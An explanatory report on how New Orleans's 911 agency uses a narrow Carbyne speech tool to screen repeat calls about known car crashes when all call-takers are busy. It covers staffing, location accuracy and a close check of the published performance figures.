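# New Orleans's use of AI to handle 911 calls

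## How 911 calls are answered in New Orleans

New Orleans's agency for 911, the US emergency number, has had an AI tool on its emergency line since the fall of 2023. The tool is used only when all call-takers are busy, to ask people calling from near an already reported car crash whether they are calling about that crash. In August 2026 the Shreveport Times, a Louisiana newspaper, wrongly reported that the city would use AI instead of people to answer 911 calls, and national outlets repeated the story. Axios explained the error in *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

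The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD) handles 911 calls in New Orleans. It published *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) in response to the story that it was doing so. OPCD also runs 311, the number for city information and non-emergency requests, where it plans a separate AI agent. Louisiana's legislature created OPCD in 1982 to set up an emergency telephone service for Orleans Parish, which covers the same area as the city. Various city departments used to assign their own people to the call center. According to the notes to OPCD's *Financial Statements* for 2025, an agreement of April 2016 ended that and brought emergency communications for police, fire, ambulances and homeland security into one building under one organization.

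### From the phone to the crew

911 work is split between call-takers, who answer the phone and question callers, and dispatchers, who send police, firefighters or an ambulance. News reports often call both "dispatchers", which has caused some of the confusion about what AI does in New Orleans.

Suppose a woman calls from her mobile phone because her husband has chest pain. Her call reaches OPCD over AT&T's emergency network and appears in Carbyne's call-handling software with an estimate of her location. Carbyne (2022) listed three sources for that estimate when OPCD adopted the system: a position taken from the phone on demand, Advanced Mobile Location (which makes a phone send its position automatically when someone dials an emergency number), and triangulation from cell towers. A position from cell towers can be off by hundreds of meters, so the call-taker still needs to ask for the address.

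The call-taker then asks scripted questions. OPCD uses protocols from the company Priority Dispatch, and the caller's answers produce a code that determines the type of incident and its priority. For police calls, a working group of OPCD and police staff decided in advance which priority each code should carry, according to the minutes of OPCD's *Regular Board Meeting* (2025).

The result goes into the computer-aided dispatch system (CAD), software that records each open incident, its location and the crews on it. Motorola supplies OPCD's system. The dispatcher sees the new incident in CAD and sends a crew, or holds the incident until one is free. Call-takers can also check CAD to see whether a crash at an intersection has already been reported.

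A call on August 14, 2025 shows how long the stages can take. Karl Fasold, OPCD's executive director, went through it in public at a board member's request. At 10:11 a.m., a Spanish-speaking woman reported that her son, who has special needs, had left the house and was missing. The interpreter dropped off the line during her account, so the call-taker found another, asked the question again, and had the incident in the system at 10:20. Because the mother had last seen the boy at 3 a.m., the protocol treated it as a past event, which lowered its priority. She called again at 11:01 with more details, and the call-taker raised the priority. The dispatcher had the update at 11:07 and, with no police unit free, broadcast the case over the radio at 11:09. A ranking officer in the police district then had the priority lowered again, and units went out at 3 p.m.

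Most of that delay was unrelated to answering the phone, and the case was unusual. But it shows why 911 centers are wary of dismissing repeat calls, meaning calls about incidents they already know of. The mother's second call was a repeat call, and it contained the information that raised the priority.

In 2024, the median time from incident to police arrival was 10.4 minutes for emergencies and 29.9 minutes for other calls, according to New Orleans Police Department (NOPD) figures from OPCD's computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system. These times start at the incident and don't include the time a caller waits for someone to pick up. Ambulances took 17 minutes on average to arrive, and 10 minutes and 40 seconds for cardiac arrest or imminent death, according to Firehouse's *New Orleans EMS Average Response Time is 17 Minutes*.

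### The queue

When every call-taker is busy, new calls wait in order of arrival, so someone calling about a heart attack waits behind everyone who called earlier. The software has each caller's number and approximate location, but nobody has yet asked what is wrong. "The queue is blind," Alex Dizengof, Carbyne's co-founder and chief technology officer, told the Times-Picayune in a 2026 story that GovTech republished as *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*.

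Car crashes can lengthen the wait for other callers because so many people see them and have a phone in reach. Fasold said in an interview for Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash in the parish brings 20 or more calls. Dizengof spoke of hundreds of callers about the same accident at rush hour, presumably in the worst cases. If five call-takers spend two minutes on each call (both numbers are invented for the example) and twenty reports of one crash arrive together, a person with a heart attack who calls next waits eight minutes. Nineteen of the twenty calls ahead may add nothing to what OPCD learned from the first.

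Some callers hang up rather than wait that long. A call that ends before anyone answers is an abandoned call, and staff have to try to call back because OPCD cannot assume that the caller changed their mind. The person may have passed out or lost the signal. OPCD told Fox News that a call stays in the queue after the caller hangs up, and that the center can contact the caller once staff have worked through the calls ahead. It advises callers to stay on the line. Each callback occupies a call-taker, often only to hear about a crash that crews have already reached, so a surge keeps staff busy after the incoming calls stop.

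### Call volume and answer times

Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, a case study for prospective customers, reports that OPCD handles more than a thousand emergency calls a day, or over 365,000 a year. OPCD gave a figure of over a million calls a year, or about 2,700 a day, in its announcement of the AI tool, *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First to Implement Carbyne's New...* (2023). OPCD's figure includes non-emergency calls, so it is not comparable with Carbyne's.

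Incidents are fewer than calls. NOPD's count for 2024 was 206,754 calls for service from the public, about 565 a day, and only 28% of them were emergencies. A "call for service" in this sense is an entry in CAD, so twenty phone calls about one crash should add one to the total. (Fire and medical incidents are not in the police figure.)

911 centers are usually measured by how fast they answer calls. OPCD uses the target set by the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), the field's professional body, which is to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20 seconds. OPCD used to meet the 15-second target comfortably. City of New Orleans' *Percent of 911 calls answered within 15 seconds* gives a figure of 94.37% for 2019, based on data from three quarters of the year, none of them below 93%.

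OPCD later fell short of the standards. In Carbyne's case study, Fasold says it is doing its best to meet them but cannot hire enough people. In September 2025 he told the board that OPCD was answering 85% to 90% of calls within 15 seconds, the latest figure available, and that he expected to reach the national goal once seven call-takers finished training.

He credited the improvement to the additional staff. The AI tool had been running for about two years by then, but even with it and the new hires, OPCD did not reliably meet the standard.

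If a center receives a thousand emergency calls a day and just meets the target of answering 90% within 15 seconds, 100 callers still wait longer, and at 85% that rises to 150. Those waits probably cluster in surges, when calls arrive faster than people can answer them. A yearly or monthly average is a poor guide to how long those callers waited.

### Staff and money

OPCD's staff shortage is mainly among the people who answer the phones. Fasold has promised the board that he will never run short of dispatchers, because the safety of crews in the field depends on them.

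Estimates of the shortage vary with the date and with what is counted. In Carbyne's case study, Fasold says that roughly a third of his authorized and budgeted intake positions are unfilled. The case study is undated, but it includes results from 90 days of use, so it dates from the end of 2023 at the earliest. A separate count of 18 missing call-takers would match that third if OPCD had 54 such positions. In September 2025, after hiring with extra city money, Fasold reported 13 vacancies in the whole Operations department. In the spring of 2026, he estimated that OPCD was about 40% short of full staffing, a figure that Hoodline (2026) repeated in April.

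Thirteen vacancies and a 40% gap, seven months apart, are hard to reconcile unless many people left in between. More likely, the baselines differ. The first number may cover only funded jobs, and the second the staff OPCD would need to be at full strength. The explanation for the shortage also changed. The empty positions in the case study were funded, but OPCD lacked people to fill them, whereas in 2026 Fasold blamed "fiscal uncertainty". After the August story he cited both problems, writing in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that every 911 center in the country faces tighter budgets and cannot reach full staffing even when it has the funds.

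OPCD made overtime mandatory as a stopgap, but it ended the requirement after call-takers quit and left fewer people to handle the same calls. Fasold says in the case study that he decided he "was not going to burn out any more of my people."

OPCD is funded by fees on telephone lines and by money from other governments, nearly all of it from the city. The fees brought in $5.5 million in 2025, slightly less than in 2023. Operating expenses in 2025 were $18.8 million, including $13.6 million for personnel. Money from other governments covered the difference, rising from $11.4 million in 2023 to $18.2 million in 2025. The city's annual budget therefore largely determines how many people answer 911 calls in New Orleans.

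Fasold proposed spending $28.7 million in 2026, $4 million more than the year before. OPCD asked the city for $22.2 million to cover what the fees do not, according to New Orleans City Council's *2026 Proposed Budget Hearings Week One Summary* (2025). In the same week of hearings, the state's auditor put the city's projected deficit for 2025 at about $160 million. Fasold had warned the board that without the increase, OPCD would not replace up to eight people who left, and callers would wait longer. The city's revised budget set aside $1 million for OPCD overtime, according to a later City Council notice. The agenda for OPCD's June 2026 *Regular Board Meeting* (2026) included a change to the 911 fee on wireless lines.

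### Carbyne

Carbyne, an Israeli company that sells to emergency call centers, makes both the call-handling software and the AI tool. OPCD moved to its cloud-based system, Carbyne APEX, in June 2022. The main attraction at the time was the ability to work remotely, not AI. Call-takers and dispatchers can use a cloud system outside the main building, which matters in a city that may have to evacuate for a hurricane and regularly hosts very large festivals.

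A year later, Carbyne and OPCD's then director, Tyrell Morris, presented the AI tool at NENA's national conference, and OPCD described itself as the launch partner. Fasold, who has a degree in computer science and had been OPCD's director of technology, took over as executive director later in 2023. OPCD has thus been Carbyne's development partner as well as its customer, and OPCD's director appears in Carbyne's marketing. These ties are a reason for caution about figures from either organization.

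Axon, the Arizona company best known for Tasers and police body cameras, agreed in November 2025 to buy Carbyne for $625 million, as Ynetnews reported in *Axon to buy Israeli emergency communications firm Carbyne for $625 Million*. The purchase closed in the first quarter of 2026, according to an Axon shareholder letter quoted by VectorShift. Axon had bought Prepared, another maker of AI software for 911 centers, a few months earlier.

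Fasold and Carbyne first searched OPCD's call data for the source of the surges. They found that calls surged during the morning and evening rush hours, when reports of a single crash could hold up every other call in the queue.

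## How the AI handles repeat calls about a car crash

Carbyne and OPCD built the crash-triage tool for that one pattern, and it leaves every other kind of call to a person.

### When the AI answers

A caller hears the AI only if three conditions hold at once, according to OPCD's August 2026 explainer.

The AI screens calls about a crash only after the crash is in CAD and OPCD has notified responders. Carbyne's software is linked to CAD, so it has the location of every open crash in the city, as Fasold explained in the GovTech story. The first person to report a crash should always reach a call-taker, because CAD has no crash to match the call to yet. The first two calls about the Bourbon Street attack of January 2025 do not fit this rule. Screening can begin while an ambulance is still on its way.

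Every call-taker must also be on another call before the AI answers. If one is free, that person answers, however close the caller is to the crash. Fasold told Audacy in May 2026 that 90% of 911 calls go to a human.

Finally, the call must come from within 200 meters, or about 650 feet, of the crash.

If a crash at 3 a.m. prompts only two calls, the tool will probably never activate, because someone will be free to take both. When a storm ties up every call-taker, the tool asks everyone calling from near an open crash whether they are calling about it, whatever their reason for calling. Everyone else waits in the ordinary queue.

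### What the caller hears

The AI identifies itself as New Orleans 911, gives the location of the known crash, and asks whether the person is calling about it. The calls are intentionally brief, according to a July report by the television station Fox 8 quoted in Scott (2026), *New Orleans Using AI to Answer 911 Calls*.

If the caller answers "yes", the AI replies that 911 is aware of the accident. It asks callers to stay on the line if they were in the crash or have more information, and says they may otherwise hang up. Fasold says most people say thank you and hang up.

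Any other answer, including "no", a description of some other emergency, or speech the software cannot make out, sends the call back to the queue for a person. OPCD's wording, that the call returns to the queue, is more exact than Axios's description of an immediate return to a human, because the AI answers only when all the humans are busy, and they may still be busy a few seconds later. It is unclear from the explainer whether callers get their old place back. This hardly matters with two calls waiting, but with twenty, moving to the back of the line could delay someone by several minutes.

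If the software fails to recognize a real "yes" (a false negative), a call-taker spends a minute or two on a crash that OPCD already has in CAD. A false positive, in which the software mistakes a caller with some other emergency for a crash witness, is more serious. Even then, the caller stays connected and hears the instruction about staying on the line, and loses their place in the queue only if they hang up.

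If a witness answers "yes" and hangs up, the call does not count as abandoned, so staff do not have to call back. Because the center has to follow up on every abandoned call, this may save as much work as the shorter queue does. If a caller gives any other answer and hangs up while waiting, staff still call back as usual.

A harder case is a caller who says "yes", stays on the line because they are hurt, and then loses the connection. The normal callback should cover this person too, but the software would have to distinguish their call from that of a witness who said "yes" and took ten seconds to hang up. OPCD's explainer doesn't describe how it does this.

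OPCD records the audio of all these calls and logs them with the usual data. Detectives can find witnesses' contact details in the call log. Witnesses who hung up have not given a statement, though, so an investigator would have to call them and ask what they saw.

### Three callers

Suppose two cars collide at an intersection at 5:15 p.m. One driver calls 911, a call-taker enters the crash in CAD, and an ambulance sets out. By 5:18 every call-taker is on the phone.

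A man who has just driven past the wreck calls from 80 meters away. The AI asks whether he is calling about the accident at that intersection. He says "yes", learns that 911 knows about it, and hangs up. No call-taker has to speak to him or call him back. If he had seen one of the drivers run off, he should have stayed on the line, but he would have had to realize on his own that this counted as further information.

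Suppose an injured passenger calls from the back seat of one of the cars. The AI asks whether she is calling about the crash, she says "yes", and it tells her to stay on the line if she was involved. She then waits for the next free call-taker, as she would if she had said "I'm hurt" instead. The tool does not move her up the queue or alert the ambulance crew that she is bleeding. It helps her only indirectly, because the queue gets shorter each time a passer-by hangs up.

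The third caller lives 150 meters from the intersection, and her kitchen is on fire. She is inside the circle, so the AI asks her about the crash too. "No, my kitchen is on fire," she says. The software only needs to recognize that this is not a "yes" to return her to the queue. Nobody at OPCD knows about the fire until a call-taker picks up. Without the AI, she would have saved the few seconds the question takes, but she might have had more crash witnesses ahead of her.

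### What the tool cannot do, and what it runs on

OPCD told Fox News that the AI cannot end a call, dispatch responders or decide how urgently staff should handle a call. The last limit makes the product's name a little misleading, because triage in a hospital means sorting patients by how badly they need care. Carbyne also advertises the product in *Emergency Call Triage* as a way to prioritize emergency calls. OPCD uses it only to take some repeat calls out of the line, not to rank callers.

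OPCD's description suggests that the software follows something close to a fixed script and uses speech recognition. It inserts the location of the crash, plays the question and sorts the answer. Such a system can get a caller's words wrong, but it should not be able to produce unscripted medical advice or promises of an ambulance. OPCD says the technology is not a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT that composes its own replies, and that the agency does not upload these calls to any outside language model.

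Callers in New Orleans have accents and use street names that software from elsewhere misunderstands, so OPCD trained the system on recordings of local 911 calls. Accents are a reasonable worry because speech recognition can be unreliable with speech unlike its training data, as Tyler (2026) points out in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, the corrected version of the Shreveport Times article. This software has an easier task than most because it has to recognize only one answer. If it can't understand a caller's accent, the call should go to a person.

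The system accepts a "yes" in any of the several languages it supports. If a caller says "yes" in another language, the answer should count as unintelligible, and the caller goes back to the queue.

OPCD uses other AI besides the crash-triage tool. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, collected accounts from 911 officials in *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Fasold wrote there that OPCD also used AI transcription and one-way translation to help call-takers in the first moments of a call, before an interpreter joins. He planned to add two-way translation. These features assist a call-taker who is already on the line, whereas the crash-triage tool talks to the caller without one.

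### How well a phone's location fits a 200-meter circle

OPCD first used a radius of 100 meters and later doubled it to 200. This quadrupled the circle's area to about 0.126 square kilometers, or 31 acres. If a city block is 100 meters on a side, the circle grew from about three blocks to more than twelve.

The larger circle includes more callers who have nothing to do with the crash. If other emergencies were spread evenly over the city, four times as many of these callers would now get the question. The larger circle also includes more witnesses, many of whom are moving. A car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour (about 30 miles an hour) covers 200 meters in a little over 14 seconds, and at interstate speed in about half that time. A driver who passes a wreck and then reaches for the phone can be outside even the larger circle before the call connects, and would then wait for a call-taker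 like any other caller.

OPCD describes the test as a distance from the crash, so callers on the upper floors of nearby buildings may also be included. For example, a hotel guest who calls about chest pain from the twelfth floor may be within that distance, just like a driver at the curb.

The software also has only an estimate of where the caller is. The federal regulations in eCFR's *911 Service* set a minimum accuracy for mobile carriers' estimates. For 80% of wireless 911 calls, a nationwide carrier must supply either a validated street address or a position within 50 meters. Separate standards, based on outdoor measurements, depend on how the position is found. Positions from the handset must be within 50 meters for 67% of calls and within 150 meters for 90%. The limits for positions that the network works out are 100 and 300 meters for the same shares of calls.

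The table shows how errors of that size would affect the 200-meter test. It assumes that the crash location in CAD is exact, which will not always be true.

| Largest error in the caller's position | Callers always inside the circle | Callers who could land on either side | Callers always outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 meters | Up to 150 meters from the crash | 150 to 250 meters | Beyond 250 meters |
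| 150 meters | Up to 50 meters | 50 to 350 meters | Beyond 350 meters |
| 300 meters | None | 0 to 500 meters | Beyond 500 meters |

The test does roughly what OPCD intends if a caller's location is off by 50 meters, but if it is off by 300 meters, the AI could ask someone half a kilometer away about a crash they never saw, and a passenger in the wrecked car could appear to be outside the circle. Neither mistake should do much harm if the rest of the procedure works, since the first caller says "no" and the second goes straight into the queue. But the number of people who hear the AI by accident depends on the accuracy of the location data as well as the radius.

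A location error of 150 meters could have put a caller standing beside the wreck outside the old 100-meter circle. That may be one reason for the change, though a wish to catch more repeat calls would explain it equally well.

A carrier can take up to 30 seconds from the start of a call to deliver the caller's position and still meet the outdoor standards. The AI may therefore have to either ask its question based on a rough first position or wait for a better one.

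On request, carriers must also tell a 911 center how uncertain each position is by giving a radius that should contain the caller with 90% confidence. Federal rules use that radius in a similar automatic decision about which 911 center should receive a call. If the radius is no more than 165 meters and the position is available in time, the carrier routes the call by that position. Otherwise it uses the best information it has, which may be only the center of the area that a cell antenna serves. A comparable safeguard in New Orleans would skip the question whenever the caller's position is too uncertain. OPCD's explainer mentions only the 200 meters, so it is unclear whether the tool has one.

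### How the tool developed

OPCD described a somewhat different system when it announced the tool in June 2023. Once the software detected a spike in call volume, it would begin telling callers that the center was aware of the incident. The announcement didn't mention a distance from the crash or a question for the caller to answer. A spike alone is a poor guide to which callers are reporting the same event. The link to CAD and the circle around the crash let the current tool guess whether each caller is reporting that crash.

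OPCD also promised in 2023 that responders would still get all the information from the calls. That promise is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which most witnesses say "yes" and hang up, leaving a recording with little more than that word.

The tool was due to go into service in the last quarter of 2023. OPCD told Fox News that it tested the tool for several months before launch, and that staff reviewed every call the tool handled in its first three months of use.

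In July 2024, *New Orleans 911 is triaging emergency calls with AI* (Wood, 2024) described OPCD as testing the tool, though according to OPCD, the tool had been screening live crash calls since the previous fall.

A month later, Fasold told NTIA in a statement that 911 centers commonly try AI on non-emergency calls first, but that OPCD had started with crash calls on 911. He has since given Axios a good argument for the usual order, saying that an AI's mistake on a non-emergency line is an inconvenience, but on 911 "someone could die". The two positions are compatible only if the crash tool's job is so narrow that a mistake rarely matters, which is roughly what OPCD maintains.

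OPCD has not extended the tool beyond car crashes. It has explored whether AI could help with other clusters of calls, but only in a test environment, away from the live 911 system. Fasold wrote in an August 2026 statement that OPCD would not use the tool for any other category of 911 call "until and unless we can ensure its functionality." In the GovTech story he went further and ruled out ever using it for real emergency calls. Presumably he meant calls from people who need help, not repeat reports, because a car crash is often a real emergency too.

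Carbyne sells the product for a wider range of events than New Orleans uses it for, "from multi-car pile-ups to 3-alarm fires." Fires would be harder to handle because people can see smoke from far outside a 200-meter circle, so the test would miss many repeat calls. The callers closest to a fire are also the most likely to need rescue, whereas most people with a phone near a typical car crash are unhurt.

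NTIA describes an even broader use on the same page as Fasold's statement. After a building collapse, a phone system could send every call from the affected zone to a recorded message with safety and evacuation instructions, while callers from elsewhere reach a person. NTIA's example doesn't include a question like the one in New Orleans. Anyone trapped in the rubble would be calling from inside the zone, so a center that adopted the idea would at least need to let them reach a call-taker.

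### Where the accounts conflict

Accounts of when OPCD began using the tool differ by almost a year. OPCD gives the date as fall 2023 in its explainer, and the GovTech story also gives 2023. But Fasold's statement, published a day before the explainer, refers to "the past two years", which would mean the summer of 2024. Tyler repeats the two-year figure in the corrected article.

The earlier date is more likely because it matches the schedule OPCD announced in June 2023. Fasold may have rounded two years and ten months down to "two years", or may have been counting from the end of a trial period, which would fit Wood's description of the tool as a test in July 2024.

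The other disagreement, about when the AI answers, matters more to callers. According to OPCD's explainer, Fasold's statement and his interview with Audacy, the AI answers only when every call-taker is busy. But the spring 2026 GovTech story says that anyone who calls from within 200 meters of an open crash goes "immediately" to the AI. If that were right, the injured passenger would get the AI even when call-takers were free.

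Fasold described that condition to NTIA two years before the bad press of August 2026, writing that AI steps in "when all telecommunicators are occupied", and he repeated it on the radio in May 2026. So OPCD did not invent it in response to the coverage, and the newspaper most likely left it out. Still, every account of the condition comes from OPCD or its director. Call records showing how many call-takers were free each time the AI answered would confirm or refute it.

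## What the published figures show

All the figures on how well the crash-triage tool works come from Carbyne, which sells it, or from OPCD, which helped to develop it.

Carbyne's case study covers 90 days but doesn't give the dates. The tool triaged more than 3,500 "events" in that time, which Carbyne says is an average of over 40 a day, although 3,500 divided by 90 is 39. Carbyne reports over 30% fewer redundant calls "among triaged calls" and says that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds sooner on average. It also projects that the tool will take six of every 20 calls about a crash, which could save up to 16 minutes of staff time. Six out of 20 is 30%, so Carbyne probably applied its percentage to a typical crash instead of counting calls from real ones.

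In the GovTech story, Fasold estimated that the tool saves OPCD two hours of call-taker time a day, "at a minimum." He had earlier estimated that it did the work of two full-time staff. He has an interest in the tool's success, but he also asks the city for money to hire call-takers, and a tool that did the work of many people would weaken that request.

### How much call-taker time the tool saves

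Sixteen minutes spread over six calls is 160 seconds per call. It is hard to work out a daily saving from that number and the 3,500 events, and so to compare it with Fasold's estimates, because Carbyne doesn't define an event. An event could be any call the AI answers, a whole crash with all its calls, or a diverted call, in which the witness says "yes" and hangs up without speaking to a call-taker.

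The table gives the saving for each meaning. The last column assumes shorter calls, because 16 minutes is Carbyne's maximum and a call-taker who recognizes a repeat report may need only a minute.

| Meaning of "event" | Diverted calls a day | Time saved a day at 160 seconds a call | Time saved a day at 60 seconds a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diverted call | 39 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 39 minutes |
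| A call the AI answered, with 30% diverted | 12 | 31 minutes | 12 minutes |
| A crash with 20 calls, six of them diverted | 233 | 10 hours 22 minutes | 3 hours 53 minutes |

Fasold's figure of two hours a day fits best if each event is a diverted call. Even then, it is a little high for a minimum, because 39 calls would have to take just over three minutes each. The callbacks that staff no longer have to make might account for the difference.

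The work of two full-time staff fits only if an event is a whole crash. Two people on 40-hour weeks supply about 11 hours a day, close to the 10 hours 22 minutes in the table. But about 39 crashes a day with 20 calls each would make 778 calls. Orleans Parish Communication District's *2025 Budget Proposal* (2024), a presentation for its budget hearing, gives monthly counts that average about 1,245 calls to 911 a day from March to September 2024. Crashes would have to account for more than 60% of those calls, which is hard to believe.

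The same daily count casts doubt on Fasold's statement that every crash in the parish brings 20 or more calls. At that rate, 62 crashes would account for all of the day's calls, leaving none for other emergencies. Twenty calls may well be typical of a rush-hour crash on a busy road, but probably not of a minor collision on a side street.

Carbyne's phrase "among triaged calls" probably refers to a share of the calls that the AI answered. If those calls are also the 3,500 events, the tool diverts only about 12 calls and saves half an hour a day. It would save two hours only if each diverted call would otherwise take a call-taker more than ten minutes.

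Another of Fasold's figures may reconcile the two. He told Audacy that callers reach a human 90% of the time. If the AI answers the other 10%, it takes about 125 calls a day at 2024 volumes, and 39 diverted calls are 31% of that. On this reading, the events are diverted calls, and the "triaged calls" are the larger group that the AI answered. This could easily be a coincidence, because Fasold's 90% sounds rounded and he gave it in 2026. But it is the only combination here that roughly fits Carbyne's 3,500, its 30% and Fasold's two hours.

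If it is right, the tool diverts about 3% of OPCD's 911 calls and saves about a third of one full-time job.

### Why a few calls matter in a surge

The AI answers only when every call-taker is busy, so the time it saves comes when callers are waiting. The saving amounts to a third of a job, which would make little difference if it were spread evenly over the day.

Suppose a crash brings 20 calls in five minutes, each call takes 160 seconds, and eight call-takers are free when the first call arrives. The calls require 3,200 seconds of work, but eight people can supply only 2,400 seconds in five minutes, which leaves a backlog of 800 seconds. If the AI diverts six of the calls, the other 14 require 2,240 seconds, which is within the call-takers' capacity.

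This calculation assumes that all calls take equally long, that nobody calls about anything else, and that enough witnesses are inside the 200-meter circle. It also treats the five minutes as a single block of work, but call-takers can't start on calls that haven't come in yet, so some callers may have to wait even if there is enough staff time in total.

Following the calls one by one gives a better idea of the waits. If the 20 calls arrive 15 seconds apart and there is no AI, the first eight callers get an answer at once, the next eight wait 40 seconds each, and the last four wait 80 seconds each. A man who calls about a heart attack just after them, at the five-minute mark, also waits 80 seconds.

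With the AI, the ninth, tenth and eleventh callers find every call-taker busy, say "yes" to the question and hang up. After that, a call-taker comes free just before each new call arrives, until the twentieth caller, who also gets the AI. Diverting these four calls cuts the wait for the man with the heart attack by 55 seconds, to 25 seconds, which is still longer than the 15-second target. The AI takes four calls here instead of six because it stops answering as soon as a call-taker is free.

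The example depends on the first call-taker entering the crash in CAD within two minutes, before the ninth call comes in. Otherwise, the queue builds up just as it would without the tool.

The same numbers help in assessing Carbyne's claim that callers get an answer up to 40 seconds sooner on average, although the wording is odd because "up to" describes a maximum. When eight people are each on a 160-second call, one of them becomes free every 20 seconds on average. Each witness who hangs up therefore shortens the wait for everyone behind them by about 20 seconds, and two hanging up shorten it by about 40. A gain of that size is plausible for someone who calls in the middle of a surge.

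A 40-second cut in waiting time is not plausible as an average for all callers. Across 1,245 calls a day, it would add up to nearly 14 hours. Each of the 39 diverted calls would have to save other callers a total of about 21 minutes. If each of those callers waited 20 seconds less, there would have to be 64 of them in the queue behind every diverted call. Carbyne's "distressed callers" are presumably a much smaller group, but the company doesn't say how it chose them or what it compared them with.

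### Answer times since the tool's launch

If the tool made a large difference, it might show in how quickly OPCD answers 911 calls overall. The budget presentation reports that speed for seven full months of 2024, all after the tool's launch. It also lists how many people joined and left the Operations staff, which includes dispatchers as well as call-takers.

| Month in 2024 | 911 calls | Answered within 15 seconds | Answered within 20 seconds | Operations staff hired | Operations staff who left |
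|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 39,542 | 83.7% | 87.0% | 10 | 2 |
| April | 35,025 | 74.9% | 79.0% | 9 | 2 |
| May | 38,403 | 74.9% | 79.2% | 0 | 4 |
| June | 36,690 | 77.5% | 80.8% | 0 | 2 |
| July | 38,289 | 87.9% | 90.4% | 18 | 1 |
| August | 39,900 | 92.6% | 94.2% | 2 | 4 |
| September | 38,639 | 92.3% | 94.0% | 0 | 1 |

OPCD told the city that it had exceeded the 90% target in the last two months. It did answer more than 90% of calls within 15 seconds in both months, but it narrowly missed the standard's other target, which is to answer 95% within 20 seconds.

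The tool was running both in April and May, when one caller in four waited longer than 15 seconds, and in August, when about one in 13 did. Call volume cannot explain the improvement, because August was the busiest month in the table. New staff are a better explanation. Sixteen people from the classes that began in March and April completed their course and then trained on live calls. The course seems to take about six weeks, judging by the dates of a later class, so the 17 recruits who started on July 29 came too late to help much in August. April's drop in performance is harder to explain, since OPCD took fewer calls than in March and had just hired ten people. Perhaps experienced call-takers were busy training them.

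About 290 callers a day waited longer than 15 seconds in April, compared with about 95 in August. That drop is five times the number of calls the tool diverts each day. The tool may still have an effect, since each diverted call can speed up several others, but other causes could easily hide it.

A comparison of the months before and after the launch would be unreliable too. Twenty people left Operations in the last three months of 2023, just as OPCD was introducing the tool, and OPCD hired nobody to replace them. Answer times could have worsened that winter even if the tool worked perfectly.

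OPCD's board has treated staffing as the main factor in answer times. In December 2024, with the city's contribution about $1 million below OPCD's request, the chair, Jennifer Avegno, told members to expect slower answers in 2025 because vacancies would go unfilled, according to OPCD's published minutes. The 85% to 90% that Fasold reported in September 2025, after a round of hiring, was still lower than a year earlier.

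The AI is not needed when enough people are answering 911 calls, as during Hurricane Francine in September 2024. OPCD reported that it answered virtually all calls within 15 seconds during the storm, with a special staffing level in effect.

The answer-time figures may also understate or overstate the tool's effect, depending on how OPCD counts the calls that the AI takes. If OPCD stops timing when the AI picks up, the tool improves the percentage even when a caller then waits two minutes for a person. If OPCD keeps timing until a person answers, a witness who says "yes" and hangs up may not be counted. Even before the tool existed, The Lens (2019), a New Orleans news site, reported that OPCD left abandoned calls out of its answer-time measure, so people who gave up waiting did not lower the score.

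With 125 AI-answered calls a day, the choice could change the result by up to ten percentage points. That would be enough to determine whether OPCD met the 90% target in most months in the table.

### The accuracy audit

OPCD's strongest evidence that the tool is safe is its review of every call from the first three months of use. OPCD told Fox News that staff found no false positives or false negatives. A full review is believable because the calls are short. At half a minute each, 39 calls take about 20 minutes to listen to, and OPCD's compliance department had seven people in the fall of 2024.

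A review that finds no errors in *n* calls shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the tool gets a share *p* of calls wrong, and errors are independent of each other, the chance of seeing none in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

The Fox News article doesn't give the number of calls in the audit. If the audit covered 3,500 calls, Carbyne's figure for 90 days, the true error rate could be as high as 0.09%. The tool would handle about 14,000 calls a year at that 90-day pace, so up to 12 errors a year would be consistent with the audit.

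The maximum number of errors a year hardly depends on the size of the review, because three months without an error are compatible with up to about three errors every three months at any call volume. If the AI answered 125 calls a day, the review covered over 11,000 calls, and the highest error rate compatible with it falls to 0.03%. But the AI would then handle over 45,000 calls a year, so the limit is again 12 errors.

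The figure that matters to a caller with some other emergency is how often the tool mistakes such callers for crash witnesses. The audit gives much weaker evidence about that, because most people who call from beside a wreck are calling about the wreck. If one in ten of the 3,500 callers had a different reason (an invented share), only 350 calls tested whether the tool could recognize such callers. Zero errors in 350 calls is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 0.9%, ten times the upper limit for all 3,500 calls.

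The reviewers must have looked for false negatives only among calls that the AI answered, checking whether it sorted each reply correctly. Carbyne estimates that 14 of every 20 calls about a crash still reach a person. If the reviewers had counted each of those as a repeat report that the tool missed, they would have found thousands of false negatives.

Even so, a perfect score would be remarkable for speech recognition on calls made beside traffic, in several languages. Some callers surely mumbled "yes" or said "yeah, the one by the gas station." The reviewers may have counted a call as correct whenever the software failed to understand the caller and sent them back to the queue, as OPCD designed it to do. That definition is reasonable for safety, but it gives little indication of how many repeat calls the tool misses.

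A recording also may not reveal that a caller is injured. Someone with a head injury who says "yes" and hangs up sounds much like a passer-by who does the same. A reviewer would mark both calls as correct, because the tool understood the word and gave the right instruction each time. To find the injured caller, OPCD would have to check what happened next, for example whether the same number called again within half an hour or whether the ambulance crew found a patient nobody had mentioned.

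The review may also predate the change to a 200-meter radius. If so, it tested the system with a smaller radius, which would have included fewer callers with unrelated emergencies. The Bourbon Street attack came about a year after the review period.

OPCD says its compliance team still audits the tool heavily, but its August 2026 explainer gives neither the share of calls checked nor the results. Fasold told OPCD's board in September 2025 that, for calls taken by people, the team listens to a random selection and to calls from major incidents. Random selection works well for finding a call-taker who keeps skipping questions, but poorly for finding rare errors. A sample of 300 AI calls with no mistakes would rule out only error rates above 1%, or about 140 errors a year at the rate of calls in the case study.

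### What an independent evaluation could measure

OPCD has most of the data an outside evaluator would need. It logs every call the AI takes, with audio, and since 2025 its board has had a dashboard that breaks down answer times by year, month and day. Board members discussed additional statistics that September but decided to leave the dashboard as it was. Daily counts of the calls the AI answered and the calls it diverted would show what Carbyne means by an "event".

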